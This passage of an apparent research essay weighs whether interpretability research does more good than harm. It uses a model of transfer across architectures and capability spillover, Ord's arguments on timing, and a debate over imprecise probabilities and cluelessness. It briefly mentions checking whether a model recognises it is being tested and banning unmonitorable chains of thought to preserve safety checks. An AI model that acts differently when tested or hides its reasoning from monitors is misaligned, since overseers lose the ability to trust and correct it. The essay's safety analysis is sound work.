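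If timelines are long, Ord advises being less enthusiastic about approaches that depend on details of today's world. He points out that transformers did not exist nine years before his essay, and that another nine years could change AI technology as much. This supports low values of *s* for findings tied to one architecture. He also advises hedging against AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared. He thinks governments do too little of this, but people who already work on AI risk may do too much.

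Long projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that writing a book and waiting for it to have an effect takes about five years, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. That risk reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. The same reasoning applies to a five-year research programme on how mechanisms vary between architectures if one accepts his forecast, but on the AI Futures Project's November forecast, the programme would probably finish too late.

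### Which work should come early?

Timing matters for reasons besides the age of a finding. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers when different kinds of work do the most good.

Ord's reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like, so early work may address the wrong problem or use the wrong approach. Other people might also do the work anyway, or later tools might make it much easier. He thought specific research could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value if done early rather than later. A feature dictionary for a transformer could lose value this way if leading models stopped resembling that transformer.

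Several reasons favour starting early:

- Course setting changes the direction of later work, so it affects more of that work if it comes sooner.
- Self-improvement, such as training, gives people more years in which to use their skills.
- Growth, such as recruiting, increases the amount of work that others do later.
- Serial depth matters when each stage of research has to wait for the one before.

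In interpretability research, an early test of which methods work on recurrent models is course setting, because it can redirect years of effort. Training researchers is self-improvement and growth. Research on induction had serial depth, since researchers had to trace the mechanism in transformers before others could recognise its altered form in Mamba. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because he did not know how many years ahead such work has to begin.

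Ord's estimate of a tenth matches the model's *s* = 0.1, but the two differ in meaning because his includes the possibility that someone else would have done the work, or could have done it later with fewer resources. If automated researchers become able to build feature dictionaries, that alone could make building them now a poor use of resources, even if the architecture never changes.

The argument also depended on a long timeline. In 2014, Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years for the direction of the field to change. If the dangerous system arrives in 2027 or 2030, there is little time to train new people or build a field, and the form of the danger is much easier to see, so direct work on current models is more attractive. Ord allowed for some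 early technical research, partly because researchers need concrete results to give their field credibility and to learn which problems are real.

### Can anyone know the sign?

So far, each calculation has used one value for *s* and one for *C*. Someone with precise probabilities does this even when unsure of *s*, by averaging over its possible values to get a single expected value. The net value is then a single number, either positive or negative.

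People who think the evidence does not justify a single number can use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief as a set of probability distributions that each fit the evidence. Each distribution gives its own expected values for *s* and *C*. Suppose the expected value of *s* ranges from 0.05 to 0.6 and that of *C* from 2 to 6. The net value is lowest with the smallest *s* and the largest *C*, and highest with the reverse. The results below assume permanent harm.

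| Years until the dangerous system | Lowest net value | Highest net value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | +7.0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | +6.2 |
| 10 | −3.4 | +4.9 |
| 15 | −4.5 | +4.4 |

In this example, the research does more good than harm on every combination if the timeline is no longer than about 3.6 years. Longer timelines reduce the expected benefit, and beyond that point we can't say whether the research does more good than harm without knowing which combination is right.

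If the harm fades at the same rate as the benefit, the net value is (10 − *C*)*r*. This is positive for every *C* in the range, so the uncertainty about *s* does not affect the sign. Learning how long spillover lasts would therefore do more to settle the sign than a better estimate of *s*.

People who use imprecise probabilities also need a rule for choosing between options. A common one, maximality, rules out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. With a two-year timeline, research is better than doing nothing under every distribution. With a ten-year timeline, neither option is better under every distribution, so maximality permits both.

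Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the online forum LessWrong, has expressed a milder doubt. He wrote in an online discussion that he was very uncertain whether generic interpretability research is cost-effective or even net positive, though he still guessed that it was. Someone could hold this view while assigning precise probabilities that give the research a small positive expected value. His doubt was about generic research, so it may not extend to work with a definite safety use, such as checking whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

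In the same discussion, Nate Soares gave a reason why transfer might matter even in a good outcome. He thought that if people recognised how dangerous their systems had become, they would have to slow down a great deal and perhaps switch to a very different way of building AI. He wanted work on such alternatives to begin early. In that future, findings about current models could help people recognise the danger but might be little use for the systems that replace them.

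### The case for cluelessness

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni goes much further than Habryka. He argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, are clueless about the overall effects of their actions, and so have no good reason to think that one is better than another.

The argument applies to much more than *s* and *C*. Publishing an interpretability result might draw talented people into AI, change which company or country leads, reassure a regulator who should be worried, or have effects that nobody has imagined. An impartial person has to count all of these, including effects on the far future. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* quotes and disputes a passage in which DiGiovanni argues that unintended effects could easily make the long-term future much better or much worse.

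In the model, this adds another term whose expected value could be anywhere from −20 to +20. Even with a two-year timeline, the net value then ranges from −18.5 to +27. A defender of cluelessness would say we can't set the unknown term to zero by assuming that good and bad surprises cancel out, because not knowing the sign of an effect is no evidence that it averages to zero.

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a forum post, accepts imprecise probabilities but doubts that our cluelessness is complete. It appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals benefit from the same intermediate steps, such as staying alive, learning and acquiring resources. If people were clueless about everything, they could not justify even these steps. If people can in principle become less clueless, steps towards doing so should be better justified than acting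 at random.

DiGiovanni anticipates this objection. Someone who spends an evening thinking about how to make an intervention robust might end up choosing a worse one than they would have by default. The forum post replies that learning can go wrong like this in any area of life, yet people don't usually conclude that learning is pointless, and it asks what makes impartial altruism different.

The post also concedes a real difficulty, which is that new information can make imprecise probabilities less precise. This is called dilation. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the probability that a certain mechanism exists in a new architecture lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A colleague who knows both facts says only that they match: either the coin shows heads and the mechanism exists, or it shows tails and the mechanism does not. If the probability of the mechanism is *q*, the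 new probability of heads is

0.5*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)) = *q*

In the coin example, a message changes the probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Because of cases like this, some people with imprecise probabilities would pay to avoid free information. But the example depends on the message mixing a known chance with an unknown one, which a direct test of whether the mechanism exists would not do.

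Another reply is to use a less demanding rule than maximality. With a ten-year timeline and the ranges above, about two thirds of the combinations of *s* and *C* give a positive net value, if we weight them equally. Under a graded rule, this could count as a modest reason to do the research. But weighting the combinations equally amounts to choosing one precise probability distribution, which the imprecise approach is meant to avoid.

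DiGiovanni's argument has changed some people's plans. One reader commented that they would otherwise have been much more likely to work on AI safety, although they were already interested in animal welfare. But the argument does not favour stopping interpretability research, because the effects of stopping are just as hard to foresee. It also has less force for someone with a narrower aim, such as reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next few decades. That person can ignore most of the far future, but still has to account for uncertainty about *s*, *C* and how long the harm lasts.

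### Choices that help across the ranges

Even if it is unclear whether interpretability research as a whole does more good than harm, some projects can still be better than others. If two projects have the same safety value and the same spillover, the one with more general results has a higher *s*, so it is better for any timeline and any value of *C*.

In practice, general findings may also help developers more than specific ones do. Raising *s* by *d* adds 10(1 − e^(−0.15*T*))*d* to the expected benefit. For an increase of 0.3, this gain is 0.8 with a two-year timeline and 2.3 with a ten-year timeline. The more general project is still better as long as its extra spillover is smaller than this gain. This favours general methods for inspecting models, such as reliable ways to test a probe, over general theories of what makes models capable. The two can't be fully separated, because methods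 for analysing Mamba have also helped researchers raise its benchmark scores.

Testing methods early on new architectures also helps whether timelines are short or long. If researchers have already learned which activations to record and which results to trust, they need less time to rebuild their tools. In the model, cutting that time from two years to three months reduces the chance of being caught unprepared from 26 to 4 percent, regardless of when the dangerous system arrives. If automated research makes architectures change faster, this preparation becomes more valuable. Researchers can already run these tests on hybrids with public weights, such as Qwen3.5.

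Early tests would narrow the range of *s* as well. With a ten-year timeline and permanent harm, the balance is positive for every *C* up to 6 if *s* is 0.5 or more. A bad result, such as an *s* of only 0.05 to 0.1, would be less conclusive because the net value could still range from −3.4 to +1.0, depending on the spillover. Researchers would still learn which kinds of work to abandon.

A project can be good without doing well across all the ranges. A dictionary for a current model may be almost worthless after a change of architecture but very useful if a dangerous system with the current architecture arrives next year. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview from July, lists choosing the plan with the least regret over the one with the most impact as a common mistake. A research community can avoid this mistake by supporting both projects for current architectures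 and projects meant to transfer to new ones, since different people can prepare for different timelines.

Developers and regulators can also partly choose how fast architectures change. In the same interview, Ord calls for an immediate ban on chains of thought that people cannot monitor. Such a ban would discourage a move to models that reason mainly in their activations, and so preserve the written record that many safety checks depend on. Developers could still replace attention with recurrent layers, and most of the tested methods have continued to work after that change.
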